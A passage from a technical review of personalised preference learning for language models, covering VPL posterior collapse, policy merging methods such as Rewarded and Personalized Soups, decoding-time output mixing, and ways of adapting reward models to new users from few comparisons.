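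One way to measure collapse is to count active units, the numbers in $z$ whose estimated mean varies noticeably between users. A fully collapsed model has none. Another test is to replace a user's $z$ with random noise. If the predicted choices stay the same, the reward model is not using $z$.

Reducing the penalty did not reliably prevent collapse. With two user types, VPL collapsed completely at a penalty weight of 0.0000003, the smallest that Kim and Kim tried, but kept about 90% of its units active at ten times that weight. With four types, it collapsed at all three weights they tried. This suggests that the difficulty of extracting preferences from varied text contributes more to collapse than the penalty does.

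### Using the opposite user

Kim and Kim found a remedy that uses reversed choices. A developer can swap the chosen and rejected responses in all of a user's comparisons to create an imaginary user with the opposite preferences. A working encoder must give these two users different values of $z$. When VPL worked on the Pets data, the means for the opposite user were close to the original means with their signs reversed, while the spreads stayed the same. When VPL collapsed, both the means and the spreads stayed the same.

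Swap-guided preference learning trains the encoder to produce this mirror image. Write $\mu$ for the list of means and $\ell$ for the logarithms of the variances, with a prime for the opposite user. The extra loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \cos(\mu, \mu')\big) + \eta\, \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \cos(\ell, \ell')\big).$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The first term is therefore 1 if the encoder gives both users the same means and 0 if it gives them opposite means. The second term is 0 when the variances match, and Kim and Kim give it a small weight, $\eta = 0.1$.

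VPL's encoder describes each user by a normal distribution, which has a single peak and may fit complicated preferences badly. The new method also reshapes each sample from this distribution in two steps. Each step stretches the sample by multiplying it by one list of numbers, then shifts it by adding another. The encoder produces extra information about the user, which the method splits into a part that changes sign when the choices are reversed and a part that stays the same. The part that changes sign controls the shift and the other controls the stretch, so the reshaping tends to preserve the mirror image.

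The other change is that the reward model uses the latent variable $z$ to scale and shift each number in the response's embedding, so $z$ can have less influence when the user's choices reveal little about their preferences.

Kim and Kim tested the method on their own version of UltraFeedback-P, using two Llama 3 models. They set the penalty weight to 0.000003, which worked better for VPL than the other values they tried.

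| Model | User types | Ordinary accuracy | VPL accuracy | Swap-guided accuracy | Active units, VPL | Active units, swap-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 2 | 62.3% | 62.4% | 63.3% | 88% | 93% |
| 3 billion parameters | 4 | 57.1% | 57.0% | 61.6% | 0% | 82% |
| 8 billion parameters | 2 | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% | 91% | 97% |
| 8 billion parameters | 4 | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% | 0% | 96% |

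Swap-guided preference learning avoided collapse in every run and added four to five points with four user types. With two types, it gained only about one point over the ordinary model, and VPL gained almost nothing even though about 90% of its units were active. The number of active units therefore shows that $z$ varies between users, but not that it helps predict their choices.

We cannot compare these accuracies directly with those of Poddar and colleagues. With two types, Kim and Kim trained on 55,636 examples and the ordinary model scored about 62%, so their data must include many comparisons on which the types do not oppose each other. This leaves less room for personalisation. Kim and Kim also used a penalty above zero throughout, whereas Poddar and colleagues switched it off for this dataset.

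The extra loss alone was not enough. With four types, the eight-billion-parameter model had no active units and the three-billion-parameter model had 46% of its units active. One likely reason is that the cosine depends only on direction, so an encoder can produce opposite means that are too close to zero to distinguish users well.

The reshaping steps mattered more. On the larger model, they raised accuracy to 59.1% alone and to 62.1% with either the extra loss or the new use of $z$. Using all three gave 62.2%, so the extra loss added little to the other two changes. It helped more on the smaller model, where removing it lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%.

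The new use of $z$ helped most when the data were noisy. When a quarter of the preference pairs were reversed, the smaller model reached 61.4% accuracy with this change and 58.1% without it.

The method still needs several choices from each user. When the smaller model had only two to four comparisons per user, instead of up to eight, its accuracy was 58.1%, compared with 56.9% for an ordinary reward model. Kim and Kim note that users could find it a burden to supply even a set of separate comparisons. They describe how to train a policy with the new rewards but report results only for the reward model.

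Reversing a user's choices creates an opposite user who also rejects things that almost everybody wants, such as accurate answers. The mirror-image loss therefore makes $z$ reflect what the user chose, whether or not other people would have chosen the same. The reward model can learn which of those preferences are personal only by fitting the choices of many different users.

### Problems in other settings

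In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) found that VPL also struggled in longer simulated control tasks. When a robot arm had four possible goals, VPL predicted 52% of choices correctly, compared with 55% for a single reward model. Their method, which finds a few shared directions of preference and weights them for each user, reached 93% with the same information about who made each choice. They also observed posterior collapse in VPL when tasks were longer and had many possible states.

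Kalra and colleagues also object that VPL needs a fixed number of answers, so they had to train a new model for each number they tested. The simple encoder for control tasks has this restriction, but the attention layer in the language-model version removes it.

Collapse may be more likely when each user's data stay on their own device. In federated learning, devices train on their own data and send a server only updates to the model. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapts VPL to this setting. Half of the simulated users had only comparisons about helpfulness, and the other half had only comparisons about harmlessness. Under plain VPL, the two groups' latent variables stayed mixed throughout training.

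The remedy has two parts. The first replaces the standard normal prior with a mixture of the distributions that the encoder gave to other users. Each device learns how much weight to give each of those users, so the prior for a person with little data can draw on people with similar preferences. The second part adds a loss. The server sorts users into groups, and the loss pulls each user's latent variable towards a typical point for their group while keeping the groups' points at right angles to one another. The experiments used two groups, matching the two kinds of user in the data.

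Koo and colleagues also trained a language-model policy that takes $z$ as input. The policy generates pairs of responses, the personalised preference model picks the better one for a given $z$, and DPO trains the policy on those picks. GPT-4o then judged how often the policy's responses beat an untuned model's. In a test with 20 users, ten were unseen but belonged to the same two groups, and the encoder inferred their $z$ from their own comparisons.

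| Method | Helpfulness, seen | Helpfulness, unseen | Harmlessness, seen | Harmlessness, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO without personalisation | 46% | 47% | 79% | 79% |
| Plain VPL | 56% | 49% | 84% | 75% |
| VPL with both changes | 65% | 63% | 94% | 91% |

Plain VPL lost most of its advantage on unseen users, while the modified version kept nearly all of its own. Plain VPL still beat unpersonalised DPO for the users it had trained on. If its latent variable had collapsed completely, personalisation could not explain that difference, so the collapse was probably partial.

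The gains are also hard to interpret because of how the preference model uses $z$. In the published formula, $z$ adds a fixed adjustment to the scores for choosing the first and the second response, whatever those responses contain. This adjustment could represent a user's habit of picking the first response, but it could not make the model favour the helpful response for one user and the harmless response for another.

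## Training one model per preference and merging them

Model merging personalises the policy directly, by averaging the weights (the numbers inside the networks) of policies trained for different preferences. The merged model is the same size as each of the original policies, so it takes no more compute to run than one of them. It can be adapted to a new user by changing the proportions in the average, without further training.

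### Rewarded Soups

*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of merging policies trained on different rewards. The standard alternative trains a policy on a weighted sum of rewards, and must train a new one for every weighting a user might want. With weights in steps of 10%, two rewards have 11 possible weightings and four have 286. *Rewarded soups* trains one policy per reward, so it needs two training runs in the first case and four in the second.

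Each run starts from the same fine-tuned model and trains a copy of it on one reward. If the copies end up with weights $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$, the merged policy has the weights

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \theta_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1.$$

If the developer knows how much weight the user gives each reward, they can use those weights as the proportions $\lambda_i$. Otherwise, the developer can try several mixtures on held-out examples and keep the one that scores best on the user's own reward.

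Rame and colleagues trained two copies of LLaMA-7B, a 2023 Meta model, to summarise news, one using a reward model for completeness and the other using one for factual accuracy. Merging the copies in different proportions gave a smooth range of trade-offs, close to those of policies trained separately on each weighted sum of the two rewards. They measured the area between each range and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better. Merging did slightly worse than separate training on news (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186), with far less training.

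All these scores came from reward models, so the experiment shows that merging can trade one reward for another, but not that any particular person would like the result.

### Personalized Soups step by step

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, used merging to serve individual preferences. They used the six preferences of the P-SOUPS dataset, which form three dimensions (difficulty, detail and tone) with two opposite poles each. The method has four steps:

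1. For each of 10,000 prompts, the open model Tulu-30B writes two responses that aim at one pole, such as conciseness. GPT-4 stands in for a human annotator and picks the one that fits better.
2. These choices train a reward model for each pole. Pairs of two on-target responses made the later training less robust, so the data also include a neutral response and a negative one. Each prompt then gives four comparisons: the better on-target response over the other, an on-target response over the neutral one, an on-target response over the negative one, and the neutral one over the negative one.
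3. Reinforcement learning uses each reward model to train a separate LoRA adapter on the smaller Tulu-7B. This produces six policies.
4. A user picks one pole from each dimension, and the developer takes a weighted average of the three matching adapters.

Personalized Soups merges policies, though some later papers describe it as merging reward models. It uses reward models only to train the policies, and nothing scores the responses once the merged policy is in use.

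Each extra dimension adds two policies but doubles the number of preference combinations covered. Three dimensions need 6 policies for $2^3 = 8$ combinations, and ten would need 20 for $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

Jang and colleagues compared merged models against a single policy that takes the user's three preferences in its prompt and learns from the average of the three rewards. They trained this policy on all eight combinations of preferences and argue that the training it needs would grow exponentially as preferences are added. That is true only if it has to train on every combination. They retrained it when they added preferences, so we don't know how well it would have handled combinations it wasn't trained on.

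### What the judges preferred

The test used 50 open-ended prompts and all eight combinations. A judge compared two responses on each of the user's three preferences, and a response won overall if it won on more of them than it lost. These are the average win rates against the other five methods, leaving out ties:

| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Merged policies | 55.2% | 55.3% |
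| Supervised training on the responses GPT-4 chose | 53.0% | 52.2% |
| Prompted multi-objective policy | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Preferences stated in the prompt, no training | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| Starting model | 44.0% | 42.4% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6% | 46.7% |

The merged policies led on average when GPT-4 judged the responses, but trailed the prompted policy when the 24 human raters did. In direct comparisons of the two methods, GPT-4 chose the merged policy in 174 of 328 decided cases (53%), and the human raters chose the prompted policy in 86 of 153 (56%). Both margins are small enough to be due to chance.

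Another problem with the human results is that the detailed win counts in the paper's appendix do not match the averages in its main table. The counts give averages of 54.2% for merging, 57.2% for the prompted policy and 57.5% for supervised training. On those figures, supervised training, the simplest of the three training methods, did at least as well as the other two.

Merging did better when Jang and colleagues added two more styles, sassy and sarcastic, which raised the number of combinations to 16. Merging required training only two new policies, while the prompted policy had to be retrained on everything. With GPT-4 as the only judge in this test, the merged policies won 59.1% of decided comparisons, up from 53.0% with the original styles.

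Jang and colleagues also used the 50 test prompts to select policies, keeping the version of each with the highest average reward. The trained policies therefore probably look better than they would on new prompts, especially compared with methods that involve no training.

Ordinary RLHF won when GPT-4 judged general helpfulness without considering the user's preferences. The merged policies stayed about as helpful as the starting model, whereas stating the preferences in the prompt without training made responses less helpful. The main test barely measured accuracy, because judges looked only at the three preferences. Asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, one merged policy answered that bananas are "often considered a herby vegetable". Another added that the ancient Greeks and Romans used bananas to carry love letters. Such errors are partly due to the small 2023 model, but a judge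 looking only for friendliness or sass would not penalise them.

### When averaging weights works

Merging works for fine-tuned policies because they start from the same model and move only a short way from it. Over short distances, a network's output is almost linear in its weights, so averaging the weights has nearly the same effect as averaging the outputs. Over longer distances the output is not linear, and averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a bad one. This usually happens when the two were trained from scratch.

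For Rame and colleagues, linear mode connectivity holds if the merged policy scores at least as well on every reward as the weighted average of the original policies' scores. They found that it held across their tasks, and still held for news summaries and image captions when they trained for twice as long.

A merged policy can meet this standard and still be far from the best compromise. Suppose a policy has only two weights, $x$ and $y$, and two users have the losses

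$$L_1 = x^2 + 4y^2, \qquad L_2 = 4(x-1)^2 + (y-1)^2.$$

The first user's ideal policy is (0, 0) and the second user's is (1, 1). Merging them can produce only policies on the straight line between these points, where $x = y$.

| Policy $(x, y)$ | First user's loss | Second user's loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the first user's ideal | 0 | 5 |
| (1, 1), the second user's ideal | 5 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5), the best even merge | 1.25 | 1.25 |
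| (0.8, 0.2), which no merge reaches | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The two users' losses have different curvature, meaning they rise at different rates as a weight moves away from its ideal value. The first user's loss is four times as sensitive to $y$ as to $x$, and the second user's is four times as sensitive to $x$ as to $y$. A good compromise keeps $y$ near the first user's ideal and $x$ near the second user's. Merging can't do this because a single mixing proportion moves both weights together.

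If the second loss were $(x-1)^2 + 4(y-1)^2$, both users' losses would have the same curvature and merging would be exactly optimal. For a compromise that gives the second user a share $\mu$ of the importance, the best policy would be $(\mu, \mu)$, which lies on the line and has a merging proportion equal to that share.

Rame and colleagues prove a general bound for two rewards with this quadratic shape. Let $M$ be the largest ratio between the two curvatures in any direction. When both rewards count equally and each user loses the same amount from being given the other's policy, the bound implies that the best possible policy can lower the merged policy's loss by at most

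$$\left(\frac{M-1}{M+1}\right)^2.$$

The limit is 11% for $M = 2$, 36% for $M = 4$ and 67% for $M = 10$. The example has $M = 4$ and reaches the limit, since 0.80 is 36% below 1.25.

Differences in curvature between rewards can also mean that the best merging proportions don't match the user's preferences. If one reward curves three times as sharply as the other in every direction, the best policy for a user who values them equally is still a merge, but it gives 75% of the weight, rather than 50%, to the policy trained on the more sharply curved reward.

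Merging more policies can also weaken the effect of each. Suppose each policy improves one quality by changing weights that the others leave alone, and the reward is again quadratic. Merging three policies in equal proportions shrinks each change to a third of its size, which preserves 56% of the improvement in each quality. With ten policies, only 19% remains. Twenty policies, two for each of ten dimensions, could in theory cover 1,024 combinations, but a user with ten preferences could get a weak version of each. Jang and colleagues merged at most three policies, one from each of three dimensions.

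Rame and colleagues' experiments suggest that merging works best when the rewards are similar. In image captioning, merging beat separate training by the widest margin when the two rewards were closely related, but lost to it when one reward was METEOR, a metric that conflicted with the others. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that merging is likely to work less well when rewards are fully opposed. Personalized Soups largely avoids this problem because a user picks only one side of each dimension, and so never merges a concise policy with a detailed one.

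### Training on blended rewards first

In *Bone Soups*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the loss from unequal curvature by training each policy on a blend of rewards, rather than a single reward, before merging. One reward gets 60%, 70% or 80% of the weight in each blend, and the others split the rest equally.

In the two-weight example, 60:40 blends would give policies at about (0.73, 0.14) and (0.86, 0.27). Their average is (0.79, 0.21), which gives each user a loss of 0.80 to two decimal places. Both policies are close to the best compromise, so the line between them is too.

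The merging proportions must account for the reward blends used to train the policies. For example, a user who values the rewards 60:40 should get the first policy unchanged, because it was trained on that blend. The paper's method, Bone Soup, finds the proportions $\lambda$ by solving $B\lambda = \mu$, where $\mu$ lists how much the user values each reward and each column of the matrix $B$ gives the blend used to train one policy.

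This works less well for users with extreme preferences. Someone who cares only about the first reward would need three times the first policy minus twice the second. In the example, that gives about (0.47, −0.12) and a loss of 0.27, while a policy trained on the first reward alone would have zero loss. With 80:20 blends, this user's loss falls to 0.16, but the loss for each user at the midpoint rises to 0.83. The choice of blend therefore favours either users who want a compromise or users with extreme preferences.

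Xie and colleagues trained each candidate blend for a fifth of the usual time and picked the one with the largest hypervolume, which is the size of the region of reward combinations that a set of policies can match or exceed.

| Trade-off | Rewarded Soups | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| Helpful and humorous | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| Faithful and preferred summaries | 0.61 | 1.12 |
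| Factual and relevant | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Complete and relevant | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Factual and complete | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Bone Soup was better on every pair, with the largest gain on summaries. Part of the improvement may come from an extra step that moves the merged policy's weights 10% to 50% further from the starting model. Plain merging could use the same step. On summaries, a method that states the desired rewards in the prompt did better than Bone Soup, at 1.23, but it followed the requested trade-off less reliably. Reward models and GPT-4 judged all the outputs, and Xie and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

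Another remedy is to mix each weight in its own proportion. In the two-weight example, taking 80% of $x$ and 20% of $y$ from the second user's policy reaches the best compromise. Kim and Lee (2026) do something similar in *MAPES* with four adapters, trained for instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. Before training, they measured which way each value would push the model's weights, and the directions conflicted on about 71% of the weights they examined. To merge the adapters, they first choose a direction for each weight and drop the adapters that moved it the other way. A remaining adapter counts for up to twice as much if its change also agrees with the direction that improves the value it was trained for.

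Averaged over five benchmarks, MAPES scored 1.7 to 4.2 points higher than an equal merge, depending on the language model. But MAPES includes further training after the merge, which the equal merge did not get, and Kim and Lee found that ordinary DPO at this stage accounted for most of the recovery after merging. Kim and Lee also produce one compromise model for everyone, so the result does not show that the merging rule would help to personalise a policy.

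### Mixing outputs instead of weights

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, keep the trained policies separate and combine their predictions while they write. At each step, every policy $\pi_i$ gives each possible next token a probability. The method raises each probability to the power $w_i$, the weight the user puts on that policy's reward, and chooses the token with the largest product:

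$$\prod_i \pi_i(\text{token})^{w_i}.$$

This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the probabilities. Suppose one policy makes token A 9 times as likely as token B, and another makes B 4 times as likely as A. With equal weights, the combined odds for A are $\sqrt{9 \times 1/4} = 1.5$, so the method picks A.

The justification comes from the formula for the best policy under the usual penalty. If $\pi_i \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r_i/\beta}$ for every reward $r_i$, and the user's weights sum to one, then

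$$\prod_i \pi_i^{w_i} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\sum_i w_i r_i/\beta}.$$

The right-hand side is the best policy for the user's weighted sum of rewards. The result does not depend on curvature, and it is exact for the probabilities of whole responses if each policy is the best for its own reward and all used the same $\beta$. Choosing one token at a time is an approximation, because it can miss a response that starts with a less likely token. Shi and colleagues also prove that merging may be unable to produce the best policy for a weighted reward.

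They report that output mixing raised total reward by 12.8% over merging when a chatbot had to balance helpfulness, harmlessness and humour equally. The percentage is hard to interpret, because adding a constant to every reward would change it without affecting anyone's preferences. The direction is more informative, and output mixing gave better trade-offs than merging on each pair of the three qualities, though separate training on the weighted sum was better for harmlessness and humour. Rame and colleagues also found that mixing predictions beat merging in image captioning. In Xie and colleagues' tests, however, output mixing was about level with Rewarded Soups and behind Bone Soup on both chatbot trade-offs, with hypervolumes of 1.08 and 1.09.

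The drawback is that every policy has to run for each token, although adapters on a shared model reduce the memory needed. But the policies can have different architectures and starting points, as long as they split text into the same tokens. Shi and colleagues combined models with 13 billion and 7 billion parameters, which is impossible with weight averaging.

Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Souping*, combine output mixing with a way to learn the proportions from a user's choices. Their method adds up how each trained policy changes the starting model's token scores:

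$$s_{\text{user}} = s_{\text{ref}} + \sum_k \lambda_k (s_k - s_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $s_{\text{ref}}$ and $s_k$ are the scores that the starting model and policy $k$ produce before converting them to probabilities. The proportions $\lambda_k$ can be negative, so the method can steer away from a quality the user dislikes.

Chow and colleagues fit the proportions to the user's comparisons by logistic regression, in nearly the same way as the policy version of LoRe.

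Chow and colleagues assume that every reward is a linear function of the features a language model computes from text. Under this assumption, the ideal policies for different users all adjust the same features, and enough trained policies could represent any user's ideal policy. But a model has thousands of features, and the experiments used 15 to 32 policies. Chow and colleagues also acknowledge that a gap remains in their theorem even when the policies represent the user's ideal scores perfectly.

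The experiments covered three tasks, with five simulated users in each. The upper reference was a policy trained with RLHF separately for each user.

| Task | Trained policies | Performance relative to RLHF for each user | Policies needed to avoid a sharp drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to UltraFeedback prompts | 30 | 83% | 7 |
| Prompts for an image generator | 32 | 88% | 5 |
| Sleep coaching | 15 | 72% | 13 |

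Spectral Souping beat Personalized Soups on all three, even after Chow and colleagues tuned the proportions for Personalized Soups. Sleep coaching needed almost all of its policies, which suggests that 15 may have been too few. Mixing the outputs of 30 policies also loses the main advantage of a merged model, that it takes no more compute to run than one policy. A second version of the method samples from the starting model and rejects tokens that do not suit the user. It performed about as well, but it rejects many tokens when the user wants something very different from the starting model's usual output.

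### Who names the dimensions

Most of these methods have the same limits as named reward functions, because the developer chooses the dimensions in advance. Jang and colleagues let users choose preferences only from the researchers' list, and each addition to the list requires another policy.

Rame and colleagues argue that choosing proportions after training moves decisions about trade-offs from engineers to users and makes them more transparent. Engineers still choose the rewards, which Rame and colleagues see as a possible safeguard, because carefully inspected rewards could limit how far personalisation goes. For example, a merge of polite and factual policies is unlikely to become abusive, whatever the proportions.

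Chow and colleagues relied less on separate named qualities. For UltraFeedback, they started from four attributes, such as honesty and helpfulness, and drew 30 random blends, each favouring one of them. For sleep coaching, they used high, medium and low levels of five personality traits. More policies give a finer choice among the attributes, but randomly blending the same attributes cannot add new ones.

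### Where a user's proportions come from

Jang and colleagues ask the user to choose one end of each dimension, which is easy to understand but doesn't capture how much each dimension matters. Rewarded Soups and Bone Soup can use exact weights, such as 70% helpfulness and 30% humour. Few people could state their preferences that way, and choosing between two responses is easier.

In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) use Bayes' rule to infer the merging proportions from a user's choices between two responses. Each preference dimension has a reward function that scores both responses. The method starts with a probability distribution over the weights on these functions, with equal expected weights. It updates this distribution using the choices, then takes its mean as the merging proportions. With no choices, it merges the models equally.

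The researchers trained 29 adapters for summarising radiology reports, 21 for image captions and 16 for stories. Language models simulated the users, made 100 choices each and then judged the results. The table gives the Bayesian method's win rate against five alternatives, so a figure below 50% means the alternative did better.

| Alternative | Radiology | Captions | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal proportions | 91.7% | 77.1% | 64.3% |
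| Proportions inferred from a written description of the user | 59.6% | 72.0% | 58.9% |
| Proportions that best fit the choices, with no prior | 28.4% | 44.7% | 43.4% |
| Proportions fitted by a version of Spectral Souping | 24.3% | 15.6% | 33.2% |
| A separate DPO policy for each user | 37.9% | 7.9% | 36.1% |

Choices contain useful information about the proportions. The method beat an equal merge in all three tasks with as few as ten choices, and it beat using proportions that a language model predicted from a description of the user. But it did worse than every alternative in the last three rows. The prior probably explains some of this, because it pulls the estimate towards equal proportions when data are scarce, and 100 choices are not many for 29 dimensions. With up to 100 choices, however, the prior also made the estimated proportions vary less from one sample of choices to another.

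The version of Spectral Souping also differed in how it averaged the adapters. Call a LoRA adapter's two matrices $P$ and $Q$. The Bayesian method averages them separately, so an equal merge of two adapters gives

$$\frac{P_1 + P_2}{2} \cdot \frac{Q_1 + Q_2}{2} = \frac{P_1Q_1 + P_2Q_2 + P_1Q_2 + P_2Q_1}{4}.$$

Each adapter's change shrinks to a quarter of its original size instead of half, and the merge adds two products that neither adapter learned. Spectral Souping's version averages the products themselves, so its higher win rates may not come only from better proportions.

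The last row of the table shows the strongest evidence against merging. In all three tasks, the simulated users preferred the outputs of a separate policy trained on the same 100 choices to those of the merged model. With 500 choices, the Bayesian merge won 57.6% of comparisons on radiology and tied on stories, but won only 16.0% on captions. At these amounts of data, the main argument for merging is that it avoids training and storing a policy for every user.

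Real users would make the task harder because their choices are less consistent. Shen and colleagues removed much of this inconsistency from their simulated data by keeping a choice only if the language model made it again with the responses in the opposite order. Their only human test had a single annotator, one of the paper's authors, who judged stories in two roles, as a picture-book reader and as a magazine editor. In each role, the author preferred the model fitted to that role's choices.

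## Adapting to a person the model has not met

A new user has no learned embedding, no fitted weights and no comparisons to give an encoder. The system has to start from what it learned about other people and adjust as this person makes choices. How quickly it can adjust depends largely on how many numbers it has to set for each user.

### The first day

Before a new person has made any choices, methods that learn from comparisons use some kind of average. P-RLHF uses its generic soft prompt, VPL uses its prior, a weighted sum of rewards can use the training users' average weights, and merging can give each policy equal weight.

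To do better, the system has to ask. *P-GenRM* tested the value of different kinds of information on a 15% sample of PRISM. OpenAI's o3 model predicted which response each participant preferred, with these accuracies:

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 62.4% |
| The user's description of themselves | 63.2% |
| Demographic details | 63.3% |
| Weights the user set on named dimensions | 63.6% |
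| A persona that o3 inferred for the user | 64.0% |
| The user's written instructions for an assistant | 64.2% |
| Persona, instructions and weights together | 66.2% |

Participants set the weights with sliders, and one gave factuality 98 and creativity 9. Setting them takes little effort, but the weights added only 1.2 percentage points, perhaps because they help only when two responses differ on a listed quality. The results for each kind of information alone are too close to rank, but combining three kinds helped more.

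### After 5, 30 and 300 comparisons

An encoder suits a user with only five comparisons, because it was trained on many other users to infer preferences from a few choices. Regression can adjust two or three weights from so little data, but an individual soft prompt has far too many parameters to fit.

With about 30 comparisons, regression can fit more weights. *FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) gave all users the same questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions, each with several possible responses. Given the questionnaire but not the users' choices, GPT-4o named 20 features on which the responses differed, such as humour. A small language model then scored every response from 1 to 5 on each feature. *FaST* fitted 20 weights for each user with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows more than two options. Fitting the weights for eight users took about seven seconds on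 a CPU, while training full reward models for them took 50 minutes on a GPU.

The weights also predicted choices better than the full reward models. For users who wanted explanations in different styles, the weights correctly predicted the preferred response out of four 75% of the time, compared with 72% for the full models. Accuracy was about as high with only 16 answers. But GPT-4o simulated these users, and they differed only on the three dimensions from P-SOUPS, so a list of 20 features was likely to cover their preferences.

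Thonet and colleagues also trained a policy for each user, and found that feature weights can lead to better responses than any on the questionnaire. One simulated user was Grog, an aggressive barbarian in a fantasy game, who found most of the questionnaire's options too polite. A language-model judge rated how well actions suited him, giving 2.9 out of 5 to those he had chosen and 3.3 to those from his personalised policy. Extrapolation can also go wrong, as it did when P-RLHF produced empty summaries.

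With 300 comparisons, a developer can consider fitting a soft prompt or training a separate policy. Shen and colleagues' simulated users already preferred separate policies to merged ones after 100 choices. A short list of weights stops improving once the weights are estimated precisely, because it cannot represent a taste that the shared functions lack. An encoder trained on at most eight comparisons at a time may make poor use of 300. Few people will supply that many, since even the annotators in Community Alignment made a median of 67.

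The table summarises what adaptation involves. The numbers of comparisons are rough guides from the experiments, not strict requirements.

| Method | Needed from the user | Computed | Stored for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual soft prompt | Nothing for the generic one, perhaps hundreds of comparisons for their own | Further training of the soft prompt | About 41,000 numbers |
| Weights on shared functions | About 5–30 comparisons | Logistic regression | About 2–20 numbers |
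| Encoder | 2–8 comparisons | One pass through the encoder | 8–1,024 numbers |
| Merged policies | Chosen dimensions, or 10–100 comparisons | An average of adapters | The proportions |
| User-set weights | A number for each named dimension | A weighted sum of rewards | Those numbers |
| Test-time training | 4 comparisons | One forward pass | A few thousand numbers per adapted layer |
| Written description | About 3–15 comparisons | Text from a language model | The text and some past choices |

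### Learning how to adapt

Several methods train a model to adapt from a few examples. Zhao, Dang and Grover introduced an early one, group preference optimisation (GPO), in 2023. They designed it to adapt to groups of people using little data about each group, and later studies applied it to individuals.

*P-GenRM* describes GPO as adding a separate transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to predict preferences. The transformer takes in the embeddings of a few prompts and responses with the group's known preferences, along with a new case. It is trained to predict some of a group's preferences from others. For a new group, the examples are given as input and no weights change. VPL's encoder also learns from a few choices, but it compresses them into a latent variable, whereas GPO's transformer can refer back to each example. On PRISM, however, *One Adapts to Any* found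 that GPO's accuracy for unseen users was 64.2%, the same as an ordinary reward model's.

*One Adapts to Any* proposes meta reward modelling (MRM), which personalises a reward model by adjusting weights on two shared reward functions. What is new is how it learns the starting weights $w_0$. For each training user, it treats 10% of their comparisons as a new user's first choices and takes one gradient step:

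$$w_u = w_0 - \alpha \nabla L_u(w_0).$$

Here $L_u$ is the Bradley–Terry loss on those choices and $\alpha$ is the step size. The method then tests the adapted weights $w_u$ on the user's other comparisons and adjusts both $w_0$ and the shared functions to improve the result. Training therefore favours a starting point that becomes accurate after one step, even if it is less accurate before that step.

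The earlier responses A and B score (1.0, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.9) on two shared functions, so they tie under starting weights of (0.5, 0.5). If a new user chooses B, one step of size 1 changes the weights to (0.15, 0.85) and raises the predicted chance of choosing B again from 50% to 62%. If both functions' scores were twice as large, a step of size 1 would raise it to 88%. Training can therefore control how much a single choice counts by changing the scale of the shared functions.

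MRM also emphasises users whose choices it still predicts badly after adapting. It multiplies each user's loss $L$ by $\sigma((L-\tau)/\gamma)$, where $\tau$ is a threshold set within each batch of users and $\gamma$ controls how sharply the multiplier changes with the loss. With the paper's value of $\gamma = 0.5$, the multiplier is 0.73 for a user whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold and 0.27 for one whose loss is 0.5 below it.

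For unseen PRISM users, MRM was right 64.9% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the best other personalised method. On Reddit TL;DR, with 100 comparisons from each training user, the figures were 69.0% and 68.6%. The paper also reports larger gains of about 1.5% over the best other method, but these are relative gains from a version of MRM built on a newer reward model than most of the other methods used.

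Training each user's weights independently, instead of from the learned start, lowered accuracy on PRISM to 63.1%, which is worse than not personalising at all. Removing the extra importance given to badly predicted users lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. Even with that extra importance, accuracy averaged 38% among the tenth of unseen users whom MRM predicted worst. Some of that low accuracy is due to chance, because each PRISM user has few test comparisons.

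Much of MRM's advantage may come from learning better shared functions rather than from adapting to the individual. With one shared function, MRM is barely personalised, because changing a user's weight cannot change which response ranks higher unless the weight changes sign. Yet going from one function to two improved accuracy only slightly, and adding more did not help. The step size on PRISM was also only 0.001, and with the optimiser the researchers used, one step moves each weight by about that much. Unless the shared functions produce very large scores, such a step reorders only responses that nearly tie.

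### Whether models notice which response the user preferred

A simpler approach puts the user's comparisons in the reward model's prompt as text, with the labels "chosen" and "rejected". *Using Context Is Not Enough* tested whether models use those labels.

The researchers trained reward models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, giving them four comparisons from each simulated user. They swapped labels in a user's history without changing the responses, and kept only the swaps after which every simulated user consistent with the new history would prefer the other response in the test pair. A model that used the labels correctly would therefore reverse every prediction it had originally got right. On average, the models reversed 14% of these predictions.

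The models did make some use of the history. On UltraFeedback-P with two user types, adding it raised the smaller model's training accuracy from 48% to 97%. But test accuracy was only 53%, so most of what the model learned did not carry over to new data. The paper suggests the model may have relied on shortcuts, such as which questions appear in the history. Each history contained four questions from a pool of 100, so the combination of questions could help a model memorise the answer to a training example.

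Telling the model to focus on the labels did not reliably help. With two user types, reversals rose from 7% to 9%. With four, they fell from 21% to 8%, but accuracy dropped by 1.7 points.

These models are very small, and larger ones may do better. Thonet and colleagues did see weak results from two models with three to four billion parameters. Given 64 of a fantasy character's choices, the models picked the character's preferred action from three options 41% and 46% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The researchers blame the format, which required the models to answer with an option's number.

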